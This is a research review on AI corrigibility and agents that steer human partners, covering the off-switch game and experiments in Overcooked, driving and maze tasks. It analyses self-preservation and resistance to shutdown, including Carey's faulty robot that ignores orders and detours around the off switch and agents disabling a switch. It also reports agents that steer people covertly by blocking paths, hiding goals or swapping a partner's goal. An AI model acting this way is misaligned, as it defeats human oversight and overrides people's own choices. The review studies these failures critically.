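A different approach is to make the agent's uncertainty about the person part of its task. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, introduced a version of what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot earn the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities based on what the person does. It aims to get the person what they want, without coming to want the same thing for itself. For example, if its owner wants coffee in the morning, the robot should want the owner to have coffee.

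Since both players gain when the robot understands the goal, the person has a reason to teach it. A player might carry a tomato past the robot so that it sees the tomato, even though this takes a few extra steps. An observer that assumed efficient play would misread the detour. Exact solutions to such games are hard to compute, though *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a system that plays one in Minecraft.

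*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to argue that a machine can have a reason to let people stop it. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person, but does not know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

In the kitchen, the agent could put an onion in the pot, do nothing, or hold the onion out for the player to accept or wave away. Suppose the onion is worth 1 to the player with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2, which are the same 4 to 1 odds with L at 1. If the player knows what is good for them, the averages are:

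| What the agent does | Average value to the player |
|---|---|
| Puts the onion in the pot | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Nothing | 0 |
| Holds the onion out and waits | 0.8 |

The break-even rule favours steering over doing nothing, but offering is better than either. The player accepts the onion only when it helps, so the agent keeps the gain and avoids the loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting for their answer is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative. The agent defers because the person's answer is information about what it is trying to maximize.

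### When the person's answer is unreliable

If the player gives the right answer with probability q, offering the onion is worth 0.8q − 0.2(1 − q), which is more than 0.6 only if q is above 0.8. When the stakes are equal, the agent gains by deferring only to someone who is more likely to be right than it is. A noisily rational player with β = 2 is right 88% of the time, so the agent should wait for the answer. A player with β = 0.5 is right 62% of the time, so the agent would do better to put the onion in the pot itself. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

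These figures treat the player's wrong answers as random, but a false belief produces systematic errors. The player who thinks that tomatoes are quicker refuses the onion 88% of the time, as does the tomato-lover, so the answer carries no information about U. Both players accept the onion 12% of the time, so offering it is worth only 0.12 × 0.6, or about 0.07, and the agent would again do better to act at once. The off-switch argument therefore gives the agent little reason to defer when it matters most whether its partner is mistaken.

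Telling the player how quick onion soup is before offering the onion makes the offer worthwhile again. The misinformed player then accepts the onion 88% of the time, while the tomato-lover still refuses it 88% of the time. Offering is then worth 0.68, which is more than 0.6.

A designer might try to make an agent defer by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this works but makes the agent less useful, more so when it has more actions to choose from. They also note that the person is the only source of information in their game. If the agent could learn U another way, it might disable the switch, learn U, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both where the agent can get information and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

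### Uncertainty within the wrong set of goals

The off-switch argument depends on the agent being uncertain about the right things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left agents with wrong models to future work. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen with such an agent. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a risky action and a safe one. A number θ, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines how good the risky action is for the person. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and computes 2 + 52θ instead of 2 − 52θ.

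| Value | If θ is 0 | If θ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, in truth | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty robot computes it | 2 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |

The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as the off-switch argument requires. But by its own figures the risky action is better in both columns, so it ignores every order to take the safe one, and nothing it could learn about θ would change this. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. Averaged over all games, that is a loss of 2.5 per game, more than the person can make up in the other games, where they earn at most 2. A shutdown button makes no difference, because the faulty robot values shutting down at 0 and carrying on at 2 or more.

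If the designer instead hard-codes the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that does otherwise. Nine robots in ten then earn 1 and the faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. This works only if the robot cannot avoid the place where the button takes effect. If there is a detour, the faulty robot takes it. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down as well. Giving it exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down works if the detour leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if the detour leaves it slightly better off.

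Carey chose the numbers to make the loss decisive, so they show only that the failure is possible. The missing features in the simulations by Milli and colleagues are a more ordinary cause of the same failure. Suppose the kitchen agent is unsure only how much its partner values points compared with avoiding collisions. An onion helps under all of those goals, so the agent can be very uncertain about the goal and still be sure that an onion helps. If the partner refuses the onion, the agent can explain the refusal only as a mistake, and the off-switch analysis implies that it should then bypass its partner.

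Carey argues that deference should rest on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers can check, rather than on the correctness of everything the agent believes. A safeguard against some kinds of wrong model, such as the trial-period detector Carey gives as an example, leaves the agent uncorrectable when its model is wrong in another way.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

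Some of the replies make the agent better at understanding the person. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that if the person's rationality has limits, an agent will stay under their supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what they want. This rules out agents that settle on a single best guess. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since Carey's faulty robot also meets it.

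They also point out that an agent can underestimate people who must choose between two options they cannot compare. Such a person may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and the agent will mistake the change for irrationality. The player torn between points and variety would look careless, and the agent would defer to them less. Benavoli and colleagues would let people answer that they cannot compare the options. *The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that if some values have no common measure, the single reward function that an assistance game tries to learn does not exist. The paper still credits these games with handling uncertainty better than other methods.

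Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, find that correction can fail even when the person's goal is among the candidate goals. In their example, a person and a robot each have one block left to place, and the finished shape will be either wide or tall. The wide shape needs both blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

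Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a starting probability of 20%. Someone who wants the wide shape will put their block at the side, but someone who wants the tall shape will also do so half of the time. A block at the side therefore raises the probability of the wide shape only to 33%, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. The robot also completes the tall shape if the person puts their block on top. Neither move gets the person the wide shape, and the same is true for any starting probability below one third.

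The robot can correct this by treating the move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the tall shape, and knew that the robot was watching, would put their block on top to make that clear. A person who puts it at the side must therefore want the wide shape. As the person's assumed rationality increases without limit, the robot's probability for the wide shape approaches 1, provided it started above zero.

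A starting probability of zero stays at zero, though, so the method would not help a player whose taste for tomatoes the agent cannot represent. The analysis also leaves out moves that fit neither shape, which a person with an unlisted goal might make. People may also not be signalling. In the study of people crossing coloured tiles, Milli and Dragan found that a robot did worse when it wrongly assumed it was being taught. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that reading moves as signals at least makes the robot more responsive to the person, even if the person isn't signalling.

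Other replies make deference independent of what the agent believes about the person. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a small, fixed set of utilities and shows that they guarantee it accepts correction in a version of the off-switch game where neither side sees everything. That setting matters because private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown, a result by Garber and colleagues that *The Oversight Game* reports. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction strict priority over the task, so no number of soups could outweigh it.

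Fixed priority addresses Carey's objection more directly than better inference does, because the agent need not understand why the person wants it to stop. The drawback is that the agent must also stop for people who are wrong. An assistant built this way could warn a doctor about a tenfold overdose, but would have to yield if the doctor told it to. Fixed priority also protects people only once someone gives an instruction that the agent recognizes. The player who keeps walking past the onions has given no such instruction, and an agent that steers the player by standing in the aisle or setting out plates may never prompt one.

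## Experiments that steer people toward the designer's score

Several research groups have built and tested agents that steer people without words, by setting out objects or getting in their way. The team score usually goes up. To judge whether the players also benefited, we need to know who defined good play, what the researchers told the players about it, and whether the experiment could have revealed a good reason for playing differently.

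### Plates on the counter and a blocked path to the onions

Hong and colleagues wanted an agent that could learn to steer people without practising on them, since such practice is expensive and can be unsafe. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of recorded games. The program can combine useful pieces of different games. If one recording shows a player putting a plate on a counter, and another shows someone picking up a nearby plate and serving soup, the program can learn that leaving a plate near its partner tends to lead to soup being served.

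The recordings came from pairs of people playing the kitchen game. In 20 games of 1,200 steps each, both players pursued the standard score. In five more games of the same length, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients to counters, which the other player did not know about. The uninformed player could not predict what their partner would do, so the pair coordinated badly. The researchers wanted this because they needed examples of poor teamwork. They then relabelled the games with the reward they wanted the agent to maximize. Under the new labels, trips to the counter for the side task earned nothing, even though the player had a good reason for making them.

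Ten people then played with the finished steering agent and with three rivals. One rival imitated all the recorded play, another imitated only the ten best-scoring recordings, and the third had trained in a simulator with a population of other programs. The researchers collected 30 games of 400 steps for each kitchen and method. The steering agent scored higher than all three rivals, both on the standard task and on modified tasks absent from the recordings.

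In one modified task, the pair did well only if the human plated the soup. The agent put a plate near its partner and went to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The partner dropped the onion they were carrying and plated the finished soup. None of the recorded games contained this trick, although some contained parts of it, such as a player picking up a plate by mistake and putting it down on a counter.

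A second experiment used kitchens where players can block each other. A soup made only of tomatoes paid double, so onions were the worse choice, the reverse of the tomato cook's kitchen. The researchers told one player about the bonus and told the other only that they were missing some information, then recorded another 20 games in each kitchen. The agent learned to estimate its partner's current plan from the last four situations. It blocked the partner from reaching the onions and returned to its own work when the partner switched to tomatoes. With the same ten people, it scored higher than agents that did not estimate their partner's plan.

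A higher score could simply mean that the agent was a better cook. To rule this out, Hong and colleagues paired each agent with a scripted partner that always fetched onions and could not be influenced. All the agents then scored about the same, which is good evidence that the advantage with real people came from changes in those people's behavior. A second check is weaker. Pairs earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, which the researchers took as a sign of successful influence. But the pots start empty, and nobody can serve a soup until the pair have filled a pot and waited for it to cook, so the score would rise during a game even if nobody changed their habits.

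### Whether the onion-fetchers were making a mistake

The researchers defined good play by changing how many points each soup was worth. Under the standard score, every soup is worth 20 points. Once tomato soup was worth 40, anyone still pursuing the standard score was playing suboptimally. Suppose a pair needs 40 steps to make an onion soup and 60 to make a tomato soup. In a 400-step game, they can serve ten onion soups or six tomato soups.

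| Scoring rule | Ten onion soups | Six tomato soups |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 20 points per soup | 200 | 120 |
| Tomato soup pays double | 200 | 240 |

An agent that blocks the onions gains 40 points by the designer's rule. If its partner is playing by the standard rule, the partner loses 80 points from the same move.

What the ten evaluation participants knew therefore matters a great deal. Hong and colleagues say they aimed to give the human players less information than the agent, in both training and testing. Their appendix covers the program's inputs and training settings, but not what they told the evaluation participants about the scoring. If the participants wanted as many points as possible and had not heard about the bonus, blocking the onions led them to a choice they would probably have made themselves had they known about it. If they were trying to serve as many soups as possible,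 it may have led them to serve fewer, but the reported scores would look the same in both cases.

The experiment also could not detect participants who preferred onions. The scripted partner behaves like a person who insists on onions, but it served only to check where the agent's advantage came from. A human participant with that preference would have counted as a success for the steering if they gave in, and would have appeared as a low score if they held out.

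The researchers could have separated these cases by telling some participants that tomato soup was worth double and giving them a partner that did not steer. If those participants had switched to tomatoes, telling the others the same fact in one sentence on the screen would have helped them as much as blocking an aisle. All the reported comparisons were between different agents, so the study shows that steering works better than less effective machine partners, but not that it works better than telling people the facts.

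Hong and colleagues warn about agents that influence people while pursuing the wrong objective. Their example is recommender systems, which they blame for wasted time on social media and for polarization. The agents they tested estimated the partner's plan but treated the reward as known. They call giving the agent proper uncertainty "a crucial next step".

### A bonus for resembling high-scoring teams

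Sheng and Paleja call their method Influence-Based Team Steering. Its training bonus depends on Q, the grade for the current play, which combines the play's resemblance p(m) to each simulated team with that team's quality grade S(m):

Q = Σ p(m) × S(m)

bonus = 0.5 × max(Q ten steps later − Q now, 0)

The pool contains five teams, all trained to make onion soup. Their members earned extra reward for actions that made a teammate more likely to follow up within four steps, and for playing differently from the other teams. The program that estimates p(m) uses the last 20 steps, including where each player stood, what they held and what they did.

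Suppose there are only two teams, a fast one with a grade of 1 and a slow one with a grade of 0.2. If there is a 10% probability that the current play resembles the fast team's, Q is 0.28. If the agent raises that probability to 15% within ten steps, Q rises to 0.32 and the bonus is 0.02. This is tiny next to the 20 points for a soup, but the agent can earn it repeatedly, even when no soup is near completion.

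Because the grades depend only on points, the agent earns the same 0.02 whether its partner was lost or taking the slow route on purpose. The probabilities across the five teams must also add up to one, so the agent cannot represent a partner who resembles none of them. If a person is practising a longer route, the agent has to match them to whichever team moves most like them and use that team's grade as theirs. Adding simulated partners with hidden preferences to the pool would improve the matching but not the grades.

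In one of the paper's tests, Sheng and Paleja rewarded simulated agents directly for handing items to each other, since handovers are often part of good teamwork. In one three-agent kitchen, the average score fell from 105 to 48, and the researchers report that some agents got stuck exchanging items without making progress on the soup. They could detect this failure by comparing the handovers with the soup score. When the soup score stands in for what a person wants, researchers need a separate record of what the person wants to detect the same kind of failure.

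### Two people and one machine

Sheng and Paleja tested their agent with 30 people. Ten played alone with a machine, and the other 20 formed ten pairs, each with a machine as the third teammate. Everyone played three kitchens with each of three machine partners: the steering agent and two others, MEP and GAMMA, trained with varied simulated partners but without the steering bonus. The game waited for every player's move, so speed gave the machines no advantage, and the players were not allowed to talk. The researchers explained the rules and the objective but not how the machines played.

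With one person, the steering agent did significantly better in the Pipeline kitchen, where the team has to pass ingredients along a chain. The average score was 251 points, against 217 with MEP and 174 with GAMMA. With two people, it did significantly better in the Forced Coordination kitchen, with 479 points against 435 with MEP and 423 with GAMMA. These are four of the twelve comparisons between the steering agent and a rival. The researchers corrected for chance findings within each kitchen. Their reported figures imply that only the advantage over GAMMA in Pipeline would have remained significant if they had corrected for all twelve together.

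The human study doesn't show how much of the gain came from steering people rather than from the agent doing its own part of the work better. The agent differs from MEP and GAMMA in both its pool of practice teams and its bonus, and no participant played with a version that lacked only the bonus. The study also didn't test the agent with a partner it could not influence, like the scripted one that Hong and colleagues used.

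The players knew the score they were supposed to maximize, which makes it more likely that they wanted what the designer wanted. Afterwards they rated fluency, trust, the balance of work and their satisfaction, and filled in a workload questionnaire. The steering agent generally received good ratings compared with the other machines, although players in the three-member teams trusted their human teammates more. But players gave each machine one set of ratings for all three kitchens, so a rating cannot be traced to a particular moment when the agent changed what someone was doing. The published team questionnaire includes questions about whether players enjoyed the game and felt frustrated, but none about whether they had been trying to do something other than maximize the score.

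Sheng and Paleja describe the study as limited in size and scope. In the three-player Pipeline kitchen, their trained agents scored lower than a simple, hand-designed passing routine. They also warn that a steering agent could disrupt coordination between the human teammates or favour the task reward over what users prefer, and they recommend testing with data on human preferences before deployment. This warning is more pressing with two humans, because if one wants to pass ingredients along a chain and the other wants to cook whole soups, a higher shared score doesn't show which of them gave way.

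### Guidance and the feeling of being in charge

A person may also mind being steered toward a goal they share. Nakahashi and Yamada (2021), in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent*, looked for a way to improve people's plans without making them feel controlled. In their game, a participant and a machine chase two targets through a maze and have to trap one target between them. Neither player can turn back, so they need to settle on the same target early. One target is the better choice, but it is hard for a person to see which. For example, the nearer target may escape down a side passage before the machine can cut it off.

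Participants played with three agents:

- The supportive agent worked out which target the person was after and helped to catch it, even if it was the wrong one.
- The explicit agent showed the person the best target on the screen.
- The implicit agent displayed nothing, but moved in a way that made its own target easy to guess. It might take a slightly longer path upward, for instance, so that the person would see it was going for the upper target.

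The researchers recruited 100 adults in Japan online and excluded three who failed simple attention checks. Each participant played five mazes with each agent. Participants caught the best target much more often with either form of guidance than with the supportive agent, and the two forms of guidance did not differ significantly. They reported a stronger sense of having the initiative with the implicit agent than with the explicit one. They also found the explicit agent harder to work with, which Nakahashi and Yamada think may be because its display gave them more to take in.

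The designer again defined good play, but this definition is easier to accept. Participants were told to catch a target and had no evident reason to favour either one, and chasing a target that will escape is a mistake by almost anyone's standard. In three of the five mazes, the two passages had similar lengths, so the difference between the targets was smaller. Only catching the best target counted as a success, so a participant who caught the other one a few steps later would have counted as a failure.

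The implicit agent is also more flexible than the explicit one. The explicit agent assumes from the start that the person will go for the best target, and it never revises that assumption, whatever the person does. The implicit agent starts with even odds on which target the person wants and updates them as the person moves, so it can come to help a participant who insists on the other target. In this respect, participants who felt more in charge with the implicit agent were right.

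But the implicit agent expects people to switch targets, and its reward subtracts nothing when they do. It earns 100 for catching whichever target the person is after at the time. If someone badly wanted the lower target but gave it up after watching the agent go upward, the agent would still earn 100 for catching the upper one. Armstrong and Mindermann's agent exploited the same omission when it swapped its partner's goal for one that was easier to satisfy.

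A stronger feeling of initiative may therefore mean either that people kept a real choice or that they didn't notice how the machine had shaped it. When a player disagrees with the designer's goal, unnoticed influence is worse than an open instruction, because a player who sees an arrow on the screen knows what to refuse. Nakahashi and Yamada acknowledge that their survey was general and subjective. They suggest also counting how often a person's moves reverse their apparent goal, which could show influence the person did not report.

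### Drivers who lost progress when the steering worked

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) defined separate goals for human drivers and an autonomous car in a driving simulator experiment, reported in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*. Drivers saw an on-screen score that rose as they moved along the road and fell if they left it or crashed. The autonomous car earned reward for slowing them down without a collision. A driver who sped up and passed safely gained points and reduced the car's reward.

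In an early version of the experiment, the car's influence on people did not last. Forty-five people online and ten in a driving rig met the car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Over time, the online participants yielded to it less often and those in the rig made more progress. The rig drivers had already practised until they reached expert scores, so they probably weren't just getting better at driving. Sagheb and colleagues conclude that people had learned to ignore or avoid the car.

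They then built a car that accounts for how people adapt to it, and tested it with 20 drivers, who each met it 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The car was still slowing people down at the end of the experiment. Drivers found it less predictable than the two cars it was compared with, and felt they had to change their own driving more. They made less progress, which lowers their score, but had fewer collisions at the intersection, which raises it. The researchers measured progress, collisions and the car's reward but not the drivers' total scores, so it isn't clear whether the drivers did worse overall.

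The study shows that steering can succeed by the designer's measure while working against part of what the person is trying to do. It also suggests that short experiments may overstate how willingly people let an agent steer them. Growing resistance is useful evidence, because someone who works around an agent after learning what it is doing may have a goal that the agent is obstructing. An agent designed to overcome that resistance would remove the evidence.

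In a related test with 11 people who had to cross a drone's path, the researchers made the drone switch at random between bold and cautious flying so that people could not work out its goal. The drone then had to back away less often. Keeping influence by hiding the goal is the opposite of good coaching, which works better when the player understands what the coach wants and why.

### When a higher score benefits the player

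A higher score is good evidence that steering helped a player if the player knew how the scoring worked, accepted the score as their goal, and would have scored lower without the steering. Most participants in these experiments had agreed to play a game and, where the researchers reported the instructions, knew its objective, so many probably wanted points. They may also have wanted other things.

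Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, compared team scores with people's choice of machine partner. A participant and an agent caught moving targets together, and the stated goal was to maximize the team's score. One of the five agents ignored the person and planned as if it were alone. When there were few targets, teams with this agent had the highest average score, but participants' own scores were lowest with it, and they chose it in only 20% of comparisons with other agents. Neither the person's score nor the agent's predicted which partner people preferred. People preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own and, when targets were scarce, agents that took fewer of the targets the person was already chasing.

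The participants apparently wanted to contribute, which the team score did not measure. None of these agents was trained to steer people, but an agent rewarded only by the team score would have an incentive to move them out of its way. A high team score did not have to conflict with what participants wanted, though. An agent called Omit, which took the person's actions into account, came close to the best team score with few targets, and participants chose it 65% of the time.

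In another experiment, most people preferred the agent that scored highest. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports that 66 people played with three agents, and 48 of them ranked the one that averaged 476 points above the two that averaged 370 and 356. They may have preferred it because they were winning, or because an agent that predicts its partner's intentions also gets in the way less, but the ranking alone doesn't show which.

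*Controllable Complementarity* (2025) argues that objective performance is too narrow a measure of a team and that people's subjective preferences should also count. Researchers increasingly collect ratings alongside scores. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), for example, surveyed players after each game on workload, fluency, trust, coordination and satisfaction. Such ratings can show that people dislike an agent. Like any approval given afterwards, though, they are less likely to show that the agent changed what someone wanted.

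Another option is to score the outcome by the person's own list of preferences. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with users, does this with

score = (1 if the goal is met, otherwise 0) × (average satisfaction of the user's preferences)

Suppose the goal is to serve a soup, and the player would like to make tomato soup and plate it themselves. An agent that steers the player to onions but leaves them the plating scores 0.5, however fast the soup is ready. An agent that helps with the tomatoes and leaves the player the plating scores 1. The formula requires a list of preferences in advance, which is easy to supply in a benchmark but has to come from the players in an experiment with real people.

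A steering agent can also rely less on the designer's idea of the best plan when deciding whether to intervene. In *Socratic*, Seo, Dias and colleagues (2025) built a coach that watches two people work together and steps in when their understanding of the task seems to have diverged. In two experiments, it improved team performance with few interventions, and participants found it helpful and trustworthy. If two people wrongly think they are following the same plan, at least one of them has a false belief, whatever their goals. The coach could still mistake a disagreement about goals for a misunderstanding, and measuring team performance would not distinguish the two.

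Researchers can directly measure what people lose when they are steered by giving participants a private goal and scoring it separately. Hong and colleagues gave some players such a goal by paying them to move ingredients to counters, without telling their partners, and used those games as training data. If they had also given some of the evaluation participants a similar private reward, they could have measured how much of it each player lost while the team score went up.

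## Experiments that allow for the partner's own preferences

It is easier to give a private goal to a simulated partner than to each human participant in an experiment. Yu and colleagues, who added the tomatoes to Overcooked, used simulated partners with private goals in a training method called Hidden-Utility Self-Play. They wanted an agent that could adapt to unfamiliar people who play for something other than points.

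### Practice partners with hidden rewards

The method starts from a list of things that can happen in the game. For the kitchen where the tomatoes are far away, the list has eleven entries, such as picking up a tomato, putting an onion in a pot, and spoiling a soup so that it can no longer earn anything. Training then has four steps:

1. The program draws a random weight for each entry from two or three permitted values. Picking up a tomato can be worth 0, 10 or 20, for example, and putting an onion in a pot −10, 0 or 10. The points for serving soup count either in full or not at all.
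2. For each set of weights, the program trains two players together. One pursues the hidden reward that the weights define, and the other pursues the game's points.
3. The program keeps the hidden-reward players whose habits differ most. Yu and colleagues trained 36 and kept 18, then added 18 partners trained only on the game's points, including some from early in their training.
4. A new agent plays with partners drawn at random from this pool and learns to score as many points as it can with them. It has a memory, so it can use a partner's earlier moves to work out how to respond.

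The permitted weights allow about 35,000 combinations, but many lead to the same behaviour. Yu and colleagues found that keeping the duplicates made the final agent worse in two of three kitchens, so the program treats two partners who fetch tomatoes for different reasons as copies of each other. This is consistent with their lemma that any fixed way of playing is optimal under some hidden reward.

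### How the agent played with tomato cooks

One of the test partners was a script that only tried to put tomatoes in the pots. With this partner, the new agent averaged 278 points, or about 14 soups. Three rival agents, whose practice partners had all played for points, averaged between 16 and 23 points, or about one soup. When the script spent half of its time delivering soup, the gap was smaller, with the new agent scoring 235 points and the rivals 165 to 180.

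The scripted partner's habits were fixed, so the agent could score well only by going along with them. The test therefore shows that the agent can accommodate fixed habits, but not how it would treat a partner it could influence.

Yu and colleagues also recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. More than 90% had never played the game. The volunteers first played freely with all four agents, with no time limit, and ranked the agents by helpfulness. They ranked the new agent first in four kitchens. In the fifth, a narrow ring where players easily block each other, they preferred MEP, one of the rivals. Free play let people pursue whatever they liked, which most experiments don't. But 12 people per kitchen is a small sample, and the rankings do not record what each person was trying to do.

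Each volunteer then played 24 games, with instructions to score as high as possible. In the tomato kitchen, Yu and colleagues counted what each agent added to pots that already held tomatoes. The new agent averaged 0.21 wrong placements, such as adding an onion, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the other agents. It also correctly added an average of 1.41 tomatoes, while the other agents never added any.

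This help did not produce the highest scores. The new agent's teams averaged 332 points from one starting position and 306 from the other, while the best rival's teams averaged 351 and 321. Scores varied so much from game to game that these differences may be due to chance. In two of the other kitchens, the new agent's teams scored clearly more than the rivals' teams.

Some volunteers cooked tomatoes even after being asked to score as high as possible. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward tomatoes, but it could equally have been an error. In this kitchen, tomato soup cooks in ten ticks and onion soup in twenty, so a newcomer could easily overlook the extra walking that tomato soup requires and conclude that it is quicker. The published feedback covers what the volunteers thought of the agents, but not why they chose an ingredient. If some of them were mistaken, an agent that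 brought more tomatoes was helping them get a lower score when they wanted a high one.

### Accommodating a preference without valuing it

The final agent still maximizes the team score. If a pot holds two tomatoes, adding a third leads to 20 points and adding an onion leads to none, so the agent fetches a tomato. Its reward doesn't count the player's enjoyment. If the agent found that it could produce more soups by getting the player to give up tomatoes, for instance by filling every pot with onions first, the same reward would favour doing so. Hong and colleagues' agent blocked its partner's way to the onions for a similar reason.

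The limits of the agent's help are especially clear in the tomato kitchen, where Yu and colleagues guided training with extra rewards for joining a tomato soup that the partner had started and a penalty for starting one. The agent earned 10 for picking up a tomato when a pot held only tomatoes and its partner wasn't carrying one, and 5 for adding a tomato that kept the pot's value as high as possible. It lost 15 for putting a tomato into an empty pot.

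The paper describes these extra rewards as part of training for all the methods. But the rival agents' practice partners cooked only onions, so those agents would rarely have had a chance to earn the rewards for helping with tomatoes. The new agent had that chance because it practiced with tomato cooks. Its helpfulness therefore depended on the designers having thought in advance to include both partners who like tomatoes and rewards for helping them.

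Yu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows the game has to choose the list of events. Their list has no entry for taking a particular route, working at a relaxed pace, or being left alone. The agent would mistake a player practising the longer route for a tomato-lover and spoil the practice by carrying tomatoes over. Adding an entry for routes might help, but the designer would have to anticipate that someone might care about them. The researchers suggest that future methods could learn the rewards instead, but learning them from behaviour would bring back the problem of telling preferences from mistakes.

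### Whether people give up points for a considerate partner

If people care about more than the score, they may choose a partner that earns fewer points. Mayer and colleagues tested this with 287 people in their target-catching game. Each person played three-minute rounds with two of the five agents, once with at most 5 targets on the screen and once with at most 15. After each pair of rounds, they chose the agent they preferred. About 29 people compared each pair of agents.

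The agent called Ignorant planned without regard to the person. The other four left alone any target that the person had clicked on:

- Omit made no other change.
- Divide also stayed in the half of the field away from the person.
- Delay paused between targets for about as long as the person did.
- Bottom-Feeder went for the least valuable targets.

In every pairing of a considerate agent with Ignorant, between 71% and 86% of people chose the considerate agent. With few targets, 82% chose Omit over Ignorant, although Ignorant's teams scored slightly more. With many targets, 71% chose Omit, whose teams scored at least as well as Ignorant's. Most people therefore gave up few or no points for a partner that respected their choices.

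Bottom-Feeder is a better test of whether people will sacrifice points. With few targets, its teams scored lower than Ignorant's and Omit's, but people chose it in 67% of all its comparisons, more than any other agent. With many targets, its share fell to 44%. Mayer and colleagues suggest that going after low-value targets had become obviously wasteful. People seem to have been willing to lose some points, up to a limit, to contribute more themselves.

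The participants received a flat payment of $5, so a lower score did not reduce their pay, and their choice did not commit them to another round with that agent. The experiment also made it easy for the agents to be considerate, because they could see from each click which target the person wanted. An agent in a kitchen would have to guess this from how its partner was walking.

### Letting people set their partner's behaviour

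Another way to avoid guessing is to let people adjust the agent themselves. *Controllable Complementarity*, by McDonald and Gonzalez, describes an Overcooked agent with settings for two behaviours, putting onions in pots and delivering dishes. A person can discourage each behaviour, leave it neutral or encourage it. During training, the program changed the settings at random and added a matching bonus or penalty to the agent's reward:

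agent's reward = points for the team + (setting × how often the agent does that behaviour)

The last part is a sum over the behaviours. In training, the program drew each setting from a bell curve centred on 0, so it could be any number. When people used the controls, "discourage" meant −1, "neutral" meant 0 and "encourage" meant 1. A delivered dish earns the team 1 point. If the person discourages delivery, an agent that delivers a dish itself gains 1 point and loses 1, for a net of 0. It still gains 1 if the person delivers the dish, so it has a reason to leave deliveries to them. This agent's reward includes part of what the person asked for, unlike the reward of Yu and colleagues' agent.

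In a first experiment with 59 people, McDonald and Gonzalez hid the controls and left the settings neutral. In four of five kitchens, the agent scored higher than a standard agent trained with copies of itself. The second experiment, with 116 people, tested the controls. In each of two kitchens, people played three rounds with a partner they could adjust, three with a partner whose fixed settings they could see, and three with a partner whose settings were hidden. They then played a tenth round with the kind of partner they chose. They earned a bonus for every dish, so choosing a worse partner could cost them money.

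The researchers estimated how control affected people's ratings on 21-step scales, holding the score constant. Compared with hidden settings, control raised ratings of enjoyment by 1.39 steps and of effectiveness by 1.55. Compared with fixed settings that people could see, it raised enjoyment by 0.83 steps and effectiveness by 0.94. In the comparison with hidden settings, control raised enjoyment slightly more than one extra delivered dish did, which added 1.23 steps. The researchers' model predicts that most people would choose the adjustable partner in every kitchen.

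People's choice of settings provides some evidence that they sacrificed points for control, which these ratings do not show. In three of the five kitchens, people favoured encouraging one behaviour and discouraging the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez think that people wanted a more predictable partner. But people had only three rounds in each kitchen to try nine combinations of settings, so some may not have known which was best. Even with a bonus for each dish, a low-scoring choice could be either a preference or an error.

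The designers also had to decide which behaviours people could adjust. In one kitchen, only the agent could do the adjustable jobs, and most people sensibly encouraged all of them. A player who wanted company on the long walk to the tomatoes had no setting for this. A player who wrongly thinks onion soup is slow would discourage onions, just as someone who dislikes onions would. The agent can learn from the controls what a person wants it to do, but not whether they would still want it if they knew the facts.

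### Guiding a person and yielding if they persist

A robot can also try to steer a person and give up if the person resists. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) studied a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The robot does better when it faces the door, because its sensor can then see the way out. A person who doesn't know about the sensor may want to turn the table the other way. If the two push in different directions, the table does not move.

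The researchers describe a person by their adaptability, α, which is the probability that they switch to the robot's plan at the next step after seeing that it differs from their own. Someone with an α of 0 never switches, and someone with an α of 1 switches at once. The model assumes that people react only to the last few steps, and it allows a small chance of a random move. The robot does not know α at first, so it tries its own plan and estimates α from the person's response.

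Suppose the robot thinks α is equally likely to be 0, 0.75 or 1, and we ignore random moves. If the person refuses to switch once, the robot can rule out an α of 1, and the probability that α is 0 rises from 33% to 80%. After a second refusal, it rises to 94%. The robot then has little to gain by holding out, so it turns the table the person's way. If the person switches instead, the robot continues with its own plan. In each case, the robot chooses the course with the highest expected team score, taking into account the time lost in disagreement.

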